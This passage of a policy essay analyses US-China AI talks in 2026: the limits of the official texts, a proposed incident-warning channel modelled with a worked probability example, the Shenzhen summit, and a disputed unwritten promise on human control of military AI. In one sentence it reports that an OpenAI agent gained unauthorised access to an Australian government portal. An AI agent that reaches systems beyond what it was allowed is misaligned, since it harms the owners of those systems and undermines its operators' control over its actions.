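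In both texts, the purpose of the dialogue is to "exchange views" on risks and benefits. Neither text commits anyone to slow down, count chips or admit inspectors. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The incident channel is the most practical result. Bessent said that either side should be able to warn promptly of a serious incident involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what would happen after an alert.

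In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing finds an American agent inside a ministry's network and sees a 30% chance that the intrusion is a deliberate attack. It expects Washington to send a warning after 90% of accidents, and to send the same warning after half of its attacks to pass them off as accidents. If a warning arrives, Beijing's estimate of the chance of an attack falls to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.63), or 19%. If none arrives, it rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.07), or 68%. A channel for warnings can therefore calm a crisis when governments use it, but it also makes silence more alarming. Washington might be silent only because the company behind the agent hadn't yet noticed the problem or told anyone.

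### Shenzhen and the unwritten promise

On 11 November Bessent said the dialogue had been launched, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again eight days later in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

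These positions are compatible with a deal between the two countries, since Trump was rejecting global regulation rather than a bilateral agreement. But Washington published its new rule on chips outside China the same day. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug between the leaders, with the disputes over chips unresolved. A Chinese official judging American aims had to consider both the leaders' display of warmth and the new rule, which was harder to fake.

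The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but Voice of America reported that it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), instead highlights the intention to draw up an "action plan" for strategic stability.

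Xi may have made the promise and preferred not to publish it, or he may have said something general that Bessent heard as a commitment. American officials could later accuse China of breaking a promise that Chinese officials don't think they made. Acemoglu and Wolitzky would call this a misunderstanding. Even a written promise could be misunderstood, because a human could be "involved" by approving each strike or just by switching the system on.

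### Trust or time

People who favour talks mostly make modest claims for them. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a permanent forum, drawing on lessons from the one the American and Chinese militaries use to discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last if officials meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and see some practical value in attending. MacCarthy and Schonander want officials to exchange technical advice on problems such as hacking and unreliable AI, and to leave out chip controls and access to American models.

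Many Chinese scholars agree that the scope should be narrow. The newsletter AI Safety in China quotes an expert who calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and suggests joint exercises, shared definitions and technical exchanges on how to test models. The SI dialogue and the disputes over 通用人工智能 both show why shared definitions might be needed.

Unofficial meetings, which diplomats call *Track II* dialogues, can help prepare for an agreement. They bring together scholars, business people and former officials who can speculate without committing their governments. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) published a consensus text from one held in October 2025. Both delegations described AI as a source of future competitiveness and of risks that no country can deal with alone. People who attend such meetings tend to believe in dialogue already, so their agreement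 is weak evidence of what either government thinks. The meetings can also backfire, as the request for Mythos at the Singapore dialogue did.

Experts at CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, suggest that keeping communication channels open may itself reduce risk. That seems right for accidents, because officials who know one another can ask what happened before they respond, even if neither side trusts the other's long-term aims.

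The opposing case is that governments use talks to gain time. According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it was losing its lead, and they pointed to China's AI partnerships with 28 countries. An article in China-US Focus argues that Washington can't build trust through an AI dialogue while it suppresses Chinese technology. Americans who think China is catching up worry that Beijing would use talks to gain time, because any delay could help the country that is behind.

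Talks gain time for one side only if the other holds back while they continue. Neither side has held back on AI. Companies in both countries have kept training new models, and the official texts contain no request that they stop. The suspicion that the other side is talking to gain time makes more sense for trade. Beijing might keep talking to delay the next chip restriction, and Washington might do so to keep Chinese minerals flowing. If Beijing was trying to delay restrictions, the November chip rule suggests that it failed.

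Attending a meeting is poor evidence of a government's sincerity, since sincere and cynical governments would both attend. An early report of an embarrassing accident would be better evidence, because a government that only wanted to gain time would have little reason to admit a failure and risk revealing what the AI could do. Even then, the report would show only that the government was willing to manage accidents, and it might still be unwilling to slow down.
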